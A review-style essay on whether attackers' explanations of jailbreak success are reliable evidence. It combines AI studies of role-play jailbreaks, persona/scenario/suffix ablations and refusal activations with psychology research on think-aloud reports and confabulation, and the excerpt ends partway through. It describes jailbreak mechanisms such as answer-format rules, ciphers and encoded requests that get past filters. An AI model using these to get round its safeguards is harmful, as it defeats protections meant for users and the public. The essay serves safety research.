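# Attackers' own explanations as evidence of why jailbreaks work

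## What an explanation of a jailbreak claims

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. People who write jailbreaks usually have a view on why one worked, for example that the model got into character, that the request looked official, or that the dangerous word never appeared. They give these explanations in interviews and in notes filed with the attack, and developers and researchers use them to decide what to fix. It is unclear how far to trust these explanations, because attackers mostly cannot see how the model works.

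A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers then train it to follow instructions but decline some of them, such as a request for help with a weapon. This refusal training mostly changes when the model gives an answer and removes little of the information it learned, so the same request in a different form can still draw that information out. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts hand-written jailbreaks into two kinds. The first exploits competing objectives by setting the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. The second exploits mismatched generalization by putting the request in a form, such as a cipher or a rare language, that the model can process but that its safety training did not cover.

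Many companies also put filters around the model. Anthropic, for example, runs separate AI systems alongside its Claude Fable 5 model to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. Developers have made progress with such filters, but attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

How often jailbreaks succeed depends a great deal on the system. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight models whose weights anyone can download, first plainly and then rewritten with eleven known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested commercial flagship models in July 2026 for the research organization FAR.AI. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked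 on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of a thousand randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the zeros are weak evidence of how those two models would fare against an attacker who adapts to their replies.

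The easiest attackers to study are red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to military war games, where a red team had to think like the enemy. Cybersecurity adopted it before AI developers did. A red teamer writes prompts and often annotates them with a tactic label such as role-play or obfuscation, a comment on the attack's design, or a rating of how well it worked.

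### Three claims in one sentence

Suppose a red teamer writes a prompt that gives the model a character to play, sets a scene around the forbidden request, and ends with rules for how to answer. The model complies, and the red teamer says, "It worked because I gave the model a persona." NIST gives much the same explanation in its entry on role-play, saying that the technique exploits a model's "adaptability to varied roles or characteristics".

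The red teamer's sentence makes a claim about the attacker, namely that they thought of using a persona, expected it to help, and wrote the prompt with that in mind. It also makes a claim about the prompt, that adding the persona made the model more likely to comply. This means the persona was a causal feature, a property of the prompt whose removal or replacement, with the rest held fixed, changes the chance of compliance. Finally, "because" usually implies a claim about the model, for instance that it started computing its answer as the character and its training as an assistant had less influence.

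Only the claim about the attacker describes the speaker's own thinking, so the speaker is an obvious source of evidence for it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets because, they argue, it is hard to recover the rationales and assumptions behind people's choices by watching them work. They also tied their questions to datasets and papers that the participants had already published, to reduce idealized recall, so they did not treat even these reports as free from error.

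The claims about the prompt and the model are causal claims about another system, and writing the prompt gives the red teamer no special insight into either. Someone who drinks herbal tea for a cold and then recovers knows why they drank the tea, but can't tell from that whether it shortened the cold.

Researchers can check the persona explanation against data. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four role-play prompts and cut each into three segments: a persona with a description of the assignment, a scenario around the request, and a suffix with the task, rules and output instructions. They ran all eight combinations on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Adding the persona to a prompt that already had the scenario and the suffix raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points on average. Without the persona, adding the suffix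 to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the scenario to the suffix raised it by 38.4.

These numbers are not quite comparable, because the persona was added last, to prompts that already often worked, so it had less room to improve them. Still, a red teamer who credited the success of one of these prompts to its persona would be naming a real but fairly small contributor and overlooking the dull instructions at the end, which mattered a lot. Whether that explanation is false depends on whether "because of the persona" means that the persona helped or that it accounted for most of the success. People rarely specify which they mean, and a developer deciding what to fix needs to know.

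An explanation can also describe the prompt correctly but misdescribe how it affected the model. Chowdhury and colleagues found that when role-play succeeded, the models they compared still registered that the request was harmful, but this had much less influence on the reply. A red teamer could not have learned this from reading the reply, and might naturally assume that the fiction stopped the model from registering the harm. The study paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and compared the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each word position as it reads. In the three models that allowed the comparison, the difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 75 to 80% of its original strength in the later layers at the words of the request. At the point where the answer begins, only 9 to 14% was left, against 26 to 30% in cases where the model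 still refused. When the team edited the activations at that point to restore the difference, the models began refusing again.

In commercial systems, the reply depends on both the model and its filters. If an encoded request gets through, the attacker can't tell from the reply whether the encoding affected the model or only got the request past a filter that would have blocked the plain version.

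### The effect of a feature, and why one success cannot measure it

The claim about the prompt has a precise form. For a given model and a given prompt, the causal effect of a feature is

P(comply | prompt with the feature) − P(comply | same prompt with the feature replaced).

The definition uses probabilities because a model's answers vary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, under different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got different verdicts from an automated judge on different runs. One request drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. This variation makes it risky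 to draw strong conclusions from any one reply, but the figures do not carry over directly to attacks, because the requests contained no jailbreak and some of the differences came from the judge.

The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem than randomness. Suppose a prompt with a persona succeeds 60% of the time. If the same prompt without the persona succeeds 10% of the time, the persona adds 50 percentage points. If it also succeeds 60% of the time, the persona has no effect. The red teamer's success was equally likely in both cases, so it gives no reason to believe one over the other. Resampling (sending the same prompt repeatedly) would give a better estimate of the 60%, but not of the success rate without the persona, and the red teamer may never have sent that version. Earlier failed drafts offer some comparison, but they tend to differ from the successful one in several places.

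Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the same logic applies to judging whole models. If a procedure draws out harmful answers equally often from safe and unsafe models, its result is no evidence about which kind of model is being tested, however high the success rate. Kaur also points out that a measured rate is a property of the combination of model, procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling. The effect of a persona also depends on these conditions, so it may change if the evaluator counts partial answers as compliance or raises the temperature.

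Even with the right comparison, a few runs are not enough. With 20 runs of each version and success rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the average persona effect that Chowdhury and colleagues found.

The definition refers to replacing a feature because deleting it changes other things too. Deleting a persona, for example, shortens the prompt and may leave later instructions referring to a character who no longer exists. Replacing the persona with a neutral passage of similar length is a cleaner test. Chowdhury and colleagues removed segments without replacing them, so their 12.4-point difference measures the effect of the whole opening segment, including the assignment description.

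The definition also concerns one prompt, whereas Timm and colleagues report an average over many. Their measure, marginal lift, is the success rate of attacks that include a technique minus the success rate of attacks that do not, across their randomly assembled set. A technique with a good average can still contribute nothing to a particular attack. Some techniques in their data raised success across models and subject areas, while others raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same observation, that a strategy may work for one category of harmful request and fail for another, and examines the success of each jailbreak separately. The claim that role-play works therefore needs different evidence from the claim that a particular prompt worked because of its role-play.

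An experienced red teamer assembled another 500 attacks by hand for Timm and colleagues. The five techniques this person favored most strongly, compared with random selection, all had positive marginal lift, and five they left out had negligible or negative lift. So at least one expert knew a good deal about which techniques work. But people can choose techniques well without being able to say why a given attack succeeded.

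### Who acts on the explanations

Developers use explanations of jailbreaks most directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a company can usually implement a fix once it learns of a jailbreak. The fix depends on what the company thinks the jailbreak is. A narrow fix blocks the exact wording. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have done this for widely circulated prompts, so they rewrote public attacks in new words but kept the underlying mechanism. A fix that still works when an attack is reworded has to target the mechanism, which requires a correct explanation of it.

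People who build attack taxonomies also need an explanation of why a jailbreak works. In February, the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons (2026) published a taxonomy that assigns each attack to exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model's behavior. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts strategies into seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation, after a structured red-teaming challenge. Single labels keep records consistent, but jailbreaks usually combine several techniques. Timm and colleagues worked with 67 techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. If a prompt contains a persona, a scenario and a set of answer rules, classifying it as role-play amounts to guessing which part made it succeed. Maple and colleagues found role-play and template attacks among the most effective in their benchmark, but that doesn't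 show what the role-play itself contributed.

Safety training data reflects some of these guesses about why jailbreaks work. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers generated jailbreaks from familiar recipes: asking for role-play, adding adversarial prefixes and suffixes, and hiding a harmful request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance" and trains the model to give the same refusal whatever surrounds the request. A bad explanation does fairly little harm with this approach, because the model is trained against the whole disguise and nobody has to identify which part of it works. But researchers still choose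 which disguises to include in the training set based on beliefs about what works.

A narrower fix is more likely to fail if the explanation is wrong. Suppose a developer accepts the persona explanation and trains the model to be suspicious of assigned characters. The developer retries the original attack, sees the model refuse, and concludes that the problem is fixed. But if the attack worked mostly because of its scenario and answer rules, an attacker can drop the persona and keep most of the success rate.

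The patch also hurts legitimate users, such as the novelists and language tutors who often give models personas. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that models already refuse harmless requests because of superficial cues such as safety-related keywords. A persona can become another such cue. Maple and colleagues may have observed this in their benchmark, where three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Real robustness or a quirk of the scoring could explain some of the difference, but the researchers also suggest that the models were refusing prompts that looked like jailbreaks, regardless of what they asked for.

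## When thinking aloud gives a true record of thought

A red teamer who says "I gave the model a persona because I thought it would help" is describing their own thinking, which nobody else could observe. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about how far to trust such descriptions. Early laboratories trained people to observe and describe the sensations that made up their thoughts, but the laboratories' findings contradicted one another. The behaviorists who came next distrusted almost everything people said about their own minds. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that this distrust went too far. They proposed a theory of how people produce verbal reports and used it to predict which reports would be accurate. They later expanded the theory into the book *Protocol Analysis*.

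### What people can put into words

The theory uses a fairly standard picture of human memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at once, and can lose them within seconds when attention moves on. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person has to retrieve a memory before they can talk about it. So people can report a thought if they are having it now, or if they had it earlier and can still recall it. If they never attended to something, they have no memory of it, and whatever they say about it is an inference.

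Ericsson (1987), in *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement*, describes someone thinking aloud while multiplying 36 by 24 in their head. The person says things like "carry the 2", "144" and "720" before reaching 864. They don't say how they knew that four times six is 24, because they retrieved the answer in one step. Recognizing a familiar face similarly takes a tenth of a second or less and leaves only the result in short-term memory. With enough practice, people also stop attending to steps that a beginner works through one at a time. A red teamer who reads a refusal and senses that the model is close to complying may likewise be able to report the hunch but not the wording that prompted it.

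People often give a reason when asked for one, even if they have just said that a thought simply came to mind. Ericsson notes that many people asked for a word beginning with "a" say "apple" and report that it simply came to mind. If you then ask why they said "apple", they often suggest that they learned the letter and the word together in the alphabet. They may be right, but Ericsson considers this no more reliable than a guess about why somebody else said it.

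Ericsson and Simon sort reports into three levels, according to how much work the speaker has to do between having the thought and voicing it:

- At Level 1, the speaker voices thoughts that are already in words, such as the intermediate results of a sum.
- At Level 2, the speaker puts a mental image or other nonverbal thought into words, which takes time but requires no new thinking about the task.
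- At Level 3, the speaker has to do something more, such as watching for one kind of thought (a driver who must report every hazard) or working out a reason for an action.

The theory predicts that talking at Levels 1 and 2 does not change the course of a person's thinking, although Level 2 may slow it down. Talking at Level 3 can change it, because the speaker attends to things they would otherwise have ignored. When having to talk about a task changes how someone does it, psychologists call this reactivity.

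"Say what you are thinking" and "explain why you are doing that" are different requests. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) describe proper think-aloud speech as fragmentary, with unfinished sentences that people rarely correct. When people explain themselves to a listener, they unpack their thoughts, check that the listener can follow, and lean toward orderly strategies that are easy to communicate. Because people readily slip into explaining, Ericsson and Simon recommend starting with simple warm-up tasks, such as mental multiplication.

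Asking people for reasons can change how they solve a problem. Ericsson and Simon discuss a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks between pegs. People who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions than those who didn't, and then did better on a harder version of the puzzle. Wilder and Harvey later found that people also needed fewer moves if they stated their reasons silently to themselves, so the benefit came from looking for reasons rather than from speaking. Those reasons may have accurately explained the moves people made, but they are poor evidence of how the same people would have played if nobody had asked.

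### Does talking change the task?

A direct test is to give the same problems to people who think aloud and people who work in silence. In 1973, Karpf asked 40 people to think aloud and 20 to work silently as they figured out which feature distinguished pairs of letters. The talkers solved about as many problems but took roughly 50% longer, as the theory predicts when people have to translate material into words. Ericsson reports a later analysis in which the extra time disappeared once the researchers subtracted the time people spent speaking.

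In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was r = −.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would account for less than 0.1% of the variation. Performance improved when researchers also asked for explanations, as Double and Birney recount in their 2019 review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. These results strongly support the theory, though Ericsson co-wrote both the theory and the meta-analysis.

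Even if the average effect is close to zero, talking could help on some tasks and hurt on others. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had already found both effects in *The validity of verbal protocols*. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem: adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and completing visual patterns from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common reasoning test. Each student did one task in silence and one while thinking aloud. On the other two, they worked silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards.

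Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14. It had no significant effect on accuracy in the other two tasks or across all four combined. Average times rose on every task, significantly for gambles (22%) and anagrams (44%) but not for addition or the visual patterns (both 7%).

The loss on addition does not count much against Ericsson and Simon, who had warned that talking could disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory. The gambles are harder for their theory to explain, because people can easily put probabilities and payoffs into words, so talking should have been harmless. Russo and colleagues speculate that people multiplying in silence took shortcuts, and that people who knew an experimenter would hear their mistakes put in more effort. If so, thinking aloud changed the students' motivation, which a theory about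 memory was unlikely to predict.

The experiment has weaknesses too. On each task, the comparison of talking with silence was between six students and six others. All 24 had also practiced every reporting method in an opening session, including one that asked them to "explain why" they had looked where they did. Ericsson and Simon advise against this instruction, and it may have encouraged students to explain themselves when they were only supposed to think aloud. The researchers found no sign that using this method in the main sessions affected later accuracy, but acknowledged that they could not rule out an effect of the practice.

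Double and Birney describe another exception, a study in which older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, while younger adults did not benefit. The older adults' performance on three other tasks did not change. The researchers tested one explanation, that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, and found no evidence for it.

The evidence makes it reasonable to expect that plain thinking aloud will leave performance mostly unchanged, but not to assume this for a new task without checking. Writing jailbreaks is a new task. It mostly involves words, which should help, but a red teamer may also be keeping track of several earlier replies and a plan for the next few turns. Russo and colleagues recommend checking by having a comparison group do the same task in silence. For red teaming, this would mean comparing how often the two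 groups succeed and which kinds of attack they try.

Researchers also need to know what instructions participants received, because people use the term "think-aloud" loosely. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* reports a 2018 survey of professionals who test how easy products are to use. Of the 169 who used think-aloud methods, only 7% asked participants just to say the thoughts that came to mind, while 78% prompted them with questions during the session and 61% almost never ran a practice session. These methods may suit product testing well, but if red-team interviewers use them, much of what they record as thinking aloud will be explanation, and the reassuring result from the 94 studies will not apply to it.

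That result also doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. People might solve as many problems while talking and still leave out half of what they thought. Checking accuracy requires some other trace of the thinking, which is usually hard to get. Ericsson and Simon cite one study that came close, in which Dulany and O'Connell had people state a rule for sorting cards and then sort them. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would.

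### What people lose by reporting afterwards

Most red teamers describe their attacks after the fact. The accuracy of such a retrospective report depends on how much the person has stored and can still retrieve. Ericsson expects people to recall their thoughts fairly completely if the task took about 5 to 30 seconds and they report as soon as it ends. For longer tasks, he expects reports given during the task to contain more detail. A jailbreak may take an afternoon and dozens of similar drafts, and Ericsson and Simon warn that this kind of repetition makes it hard to retrieve one episode and easy to confuse it with another.

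Russo and colleagues measured the loss over a much shorter delay. When students saw only their own answer and tried to recall how they had reached it, their reports contained fewer statements than live reports on the same task, from 25% fewer for addition to 74% fewer for the visual patterns. For addition and gambles, students lost more of the early steps than of the final inferences. On the addition task, 82% of the early steps were missing but only 30% of the late ones. A red teamer with the same kind of loss would remember the idea they settled on better than the reasoning that led to it. This difference did not hold for anagrams and visual patterns, though, where students also lost most of their late inferences.

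Other students saw the original problem again while they reported. For addition, their reports averaged 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 in live reports. (The paper's text describes this as a decrease, but its table shows a rise.) People can hardly remember more steps than they took, so some of these statements were probably fabricated. A student who is looking at the sum can do it again and report those steps as a memory. Students reporting live may also have left steps out, since there was no perfect record to compare against, and only three students per task reported in this way.

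A red teamer annotating a successful attack can go through the prompt and think of a good reason for each part, whether or not they had that reason when they wrote it. They may not be able to tell which reasons they remembered and which they have just come up with.

Expecting to report their thoughts later can affect how people work. Russo and colleagues found changes in accuracy when students solved problems silently but knew they would have to describe their thoughts afterwards. They suggest that people may try harder, learn from reviewing their own work, or memorize a few steps so that they have something to say. A red-teaming project that requires a comment on every attack might therefore collect somewhat different attacks from one that doesn't. If people lean toward strategies they can explain, recognizable tactics such as role-play could turn up more often, and odd combinations that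 happen to work less often. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was writing jailbreaks.

The wording of the question also matters. Ericsson and Simon compare asking "Did you use X as a subgoal?" with asking people to report whatever they remember. A "yes" to the narrow question is weak evidence, because people can say yes without consulting their memory. If they mention X unprompted and describe when they tried it and what happened, that is much stronger evidence that they remember it. Ericsson and Simon also warn that a fixed list of answers can push people into guessing, and that the researcher can't tell from the answers when this has happened.

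Red teamers usually choose tactic labels from a fixed list. A red teamer who chooses "role-play" may be remembering a plan to use it, or may be looking at the finished prompt and picking the label that fits. Either could be a sensible way to classify the prompt, but only the first would be evidence of what the red teamer was thinking. To get that evidence, an interviewer would do better to ask what the person remembers about one particular attempt than to ask how they usually jailbreak models. People tend to answer the general question with a theory of jailbreaking, which may come more from what they have read than from what they did.

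### Three reports on one attack

A model might refuse a red teamer's plain request, then comply when they rewrite it with a character, a scene and rules about the format of the answer. The red teamer could report on this in at least three ways, and each gives different grounds for believing what they say.

A red teamer at work might mutter, "Flat no. Maybe if someone else is asking... a teacher? Okay, make it longer." If they have had some practice at thinking aloud and nobody is asking them for reasons, this is good evidence that they considered a teacher at that point and expected it to help. A researcher can check the commentary against the saved drafts, in which a teacher should now appear. Silence is much weaker evidence. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who held that such a record is reliable "only for what it positively contains". If the red teamer never mentions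 the format rules, they may have typed them out of habit or thought about them carefully while too busy to talk.

After an attack succeeds, the attacker might write, "Used a teacher persona to get around the refusal." This is still decent evidence that the persona was part of their plan, especially if they write it straight away. It is worse evidence about the order in which the ideas came, how confident they were, or what they considered and dropped. Knowing which draft worked probably also makes it easier for them to remember the attempt as more deliberate than it was. Some interviewers have shortened the delay by asking red teamers to demonstrate attacks live, but someone demonstrating a familiar attack may be repeating an explanation they settled on long ago.

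When a red teamer is asked why a jailbreak worked, some of the answer may come from memory. If they say, "I tried it without the teacher and it refused," they are reporting something they saw, and the researcher can look for that exchange in the log. But if they say that the teacher persona made the model drop its guard, they are proposing a theory about the model. They have no memory of this because they did not observe it.

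Ericsson and Simon argue that when researchers in a psychology experiment give two groups different instructions, a member of one group can't report from memory why they behaved differently from the other, because they never made that comparison. They make the same objection to asking people how they would have reacted if part of the experiment had been different. The causal effect of a persona is the difference between what happens with it and without it, so a red teamer who never sent the prompt without the persona can't report that effect from memory, however sincere and careful they are.

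Ericsson and Simon use this argument to explain the wrong answers in Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 critique of verbal reports. In many of those experiments, they say, the experimenters asked about something people had never attended to, or asked too late for them to recall it. On this view, the mistakes don't discredit the reports people give of their thoughts as they have them, but they do count against treating an attacker's answer to "why did it work?" as that kind of report.

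### An accurate report of a mistaken theory

Better interviewing can improve the record of what the attacker thought, but it cannot turn that record into evidence of what caused the model to comply. In some learning experiments, for example, the experimenter rewards certain responses according to a hidden rule, which people try to work out. Ericsson and Simon note that people often report a different rule that correlates with the real one. These people may be describing the rule they followed with complete accuracy, and they have little reason to doubt it because following it earns rewards, but a different rule determines those rewards.

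Attackers can easily end up in the same situation. If a red teamer always writes a persona and a set of answer rules together, every success with a persona is also a success with answer rules. They may truthfully report that they were thinking about the persona and that prompts with one tended to work. But in the role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues took apart, the closing instructions could greatly raise compliance even without a persona.

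Experience may make this problem worse in one respect. People attend less to steps they have repeated many times, so a veteran might add those closing instructions without thinking about them. Ericsson and Simon later stressed that experts do not automate everything. Chess masters who think aloud while choosing a move still voice plans, evaluations and alternatives, and this deliberate thinking contributes to their skill. An expert red teamer's live commentary may therefore include much of their strategy and be well worth recording, yet omit a habitual line at the end of the prompt that had a large effect on the model.

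## Experiments on people who give wrong reasons for their choices

Besides forgetting to mention things they do out of habit, people give wrong reasons for what they did, sometimes within seconds of acting. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people mostly explain their actions by working out what would plausibly lead someone to act that way and giving that as their own reason, rather than by consulting a memory of how they came to act. This feels like introspection to them, so they are sincere. Psychologists call such a sincere but false account a confabulation.

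These experiments concern how people explain their own behavior, so they apply directly to a red teamer's account of how they devised an attack, such as "I added the teacher because the model had refused a student." They apply only by analogy to the red teamer's account of why the model complied, since that account explains the model's behavior.

### Reasons that an outsider can guess

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

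Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Once people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found this solution within 45 seconds. They tended to say it had just dawned on them, and one, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly under a third said the moving cord had helped.

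Some of that third may have been guessing. Maier also used a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help people solve the problem. Everyone who saw the decoy before the real hint credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part. The decoy looks more like the solution, since both involve a weight on a cord.

In the study closest to a red teamer's situation, Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read it without the description of the baby's messy crib, some without the description of the baby, and some without either. The cuts made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected readers (less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale). Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said the description had increased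 the extract's impact.

The researchers ran an ablation, removing one part of a text to measure its effect. Readers misjudged how the passage had affected their own feelings moments earlier. A persona is often the most vivid part of a jailbreak, and a red teamer who credits it with the model's compliance is making the same kind of judgment, but about a model whose reactions they can't feel.

If people infer their reasons from what seems plausible, someone who wasn't there should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving women the file of a job applicant. They varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee at the interview, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected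 each rating. Nisbett and Bellows could measure the real effects by comparing ratings with and without each detail. Observers who never saw a file answered general questions, such as how much they would like someone who was physically attractive.

| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of participants' reports with measured effects |
|---|---|---|
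| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Participants and observers gave much the same answers about every quality. Both groups were right about intelligence (the observers' guesses correlated .98 with the measured effects), presumably because everyone knows that excellent credentials make a person seem intelligent. They were about equally wrong on the other qualities.

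Nisbett and Wilson proposed that even a correct report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Suppose a red teamer writes that they chose a teacher persona to make the request look like homework. If anyone who read the finished prompt would guess the same reason, the note may be true, but it adds little to what readers can already infer from the prompt about the red teamer's thinking.

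Nisbett and Wilson were open about the weaknesses of their own studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The influences they studied were also rarely the whole cause of people's behavior. In one study, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. A student who said "My mother uses Tide" may have been right. The experiment shows that the students as a group overlooked an influence, but not which students did.

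### Explaining a choice they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect when people give false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

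People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting those they mentioned only afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Unlimited time to choose helped, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people noticed no more than 27% of swaps as they happened. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

Most people were as ready to explain the choice they had not made as the ones they had made. Johansson and colleagues had raters score all the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between the two kinds. Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blond woman might say that they liked her dark hair. These can't have been the original reasons. Other explanations described the face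 that the person had really chosen, so at least part of the original reason sometimes survived.

The Psychologist reports Johansson as saying that interviews with the participants afterwards counted against the possibility that they had noticed the swap but been afraid to mention it. The same group repeated the experiment with jams and teas in *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010). People chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it after the researchers had secretly switched the contents of the containers. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Lack of motivation does not seem to explain this, because a manipulation that bore on motivation made no difference to detection, according to The Psychologist. McLaughlin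 and Somerville (2013), who used the method in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, write that many participants in the earlier experiments missed such changes even when researchers took attention, engagement and social effects into account.

Choice blindness is a good reason not to judge an explanation by how confident or detailed it is. It is weaker evidence that ordinary explanations are false. The experimenters had swapped the photo people chose for another one, so someone who honestly described the face in their hand was likely to give a wrong reason for their choice. When there was no swap, the explanations may have been true, but the experiment didn't test whether they were.

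A red teamer with a folder of near-identical drafts could easily open the wrong one, even if nobody secretly swaps their prompts. They might then explain, in good faith and in some detail, a line they had decided not to use. Saving the exact prompt with each annotation would prevent this mistake.

### What the critics dispute

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that no result could prove Nisbett and Wilson's theory wrong, and that the pair had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. They also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalyzed the data from the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes.

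That reanalysis matters because the job-applicant study is the main support for the claim that participants do no better than observers. The correlations in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because each compares average reports with average effects across only five data points, one for each detail. Averaging also hides whether the people whom a detail influenced most reported the most influence, as we would expect if they knew what had influenced them.

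Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop another of Smith and Miller's objections, which concerns the stocking study. Suppose a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair if it seems at least as good as the last. With identical stockings, this rule leads to the pair on the far right. The shopper would be right to say they chose by quality, because position mattered only by setting the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and picks the last one. It would be odd to say that Thursday unconsciously influenced them. The original researchers did not ask shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, which they would have needed to do to show that the shoppers were wrong about their reasons.

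*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, makes the related argument that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper target of introspection. The same distinction applies to red teamers' reports. A red teamer may accurately report that they chose a teacher persona because teachers seem trustworthy, without knowing that the thought came from a forum post they read last week.

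The stockings were also an odd test because participants had no good reason to prefer any pair. A philosopher's commentary on Newell and Shanks calls the setup "a virtual invitation to confabulation" and compares it to judging color vision in low light. People might report their reasons well when they have some and invent them only when they don't. If so, a red teamer could explain the choice of a persona they had deliberated over much better than a choice between two phrasings that seemed equally good.

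These objections badly weaken the stocking study, but they don't explain why readers credited the crib description with an effect it didn't have. The way the researchers asked about it might. If someone shows you a passage and asks how it affected you, the question implies that it did. Adair and Spinner argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up once you allow for cues of this kind, and Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that such cues might have contributed. An annotation form with the question "Which technique made this attack work?" has the same problem, since the wording makes it hard to answer that none of them did.

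Newell and Shanks cite Wright and Rip (1981), among others, as clear evidence that people can predict their own responses better than observers can. They find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision making they reviewed. Like Ericsson and Simon, they attribute many apparent failures of self-knowledge to poor questioning. In a reply, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues agree that nobody has established a role for an "intelligent" unconscious, but warn readers against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist.

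Newell and Shanks recommend asking people promptly, about information they actually used, and with the original material in front of them. But the experiment by Russo and colleagues suggested that seeing the material again also makes it easier to invent an account of it.

### Comparing stated weights with fitted weights

Many decisions involve weighing several factors at once, and here researchers can check people's explanations with numbers. Suppose a stockbroker rates a long list of stocks, each described by figures such as its earnings ratio and growth potential. A researcher can fit a formula to the ratings,

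rating = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is one of the figures and each w is the weight that best reproduces the broker's ratings. The broker then says how much each figure mattered, and the researcher compares the stated weights with the fitted ones.

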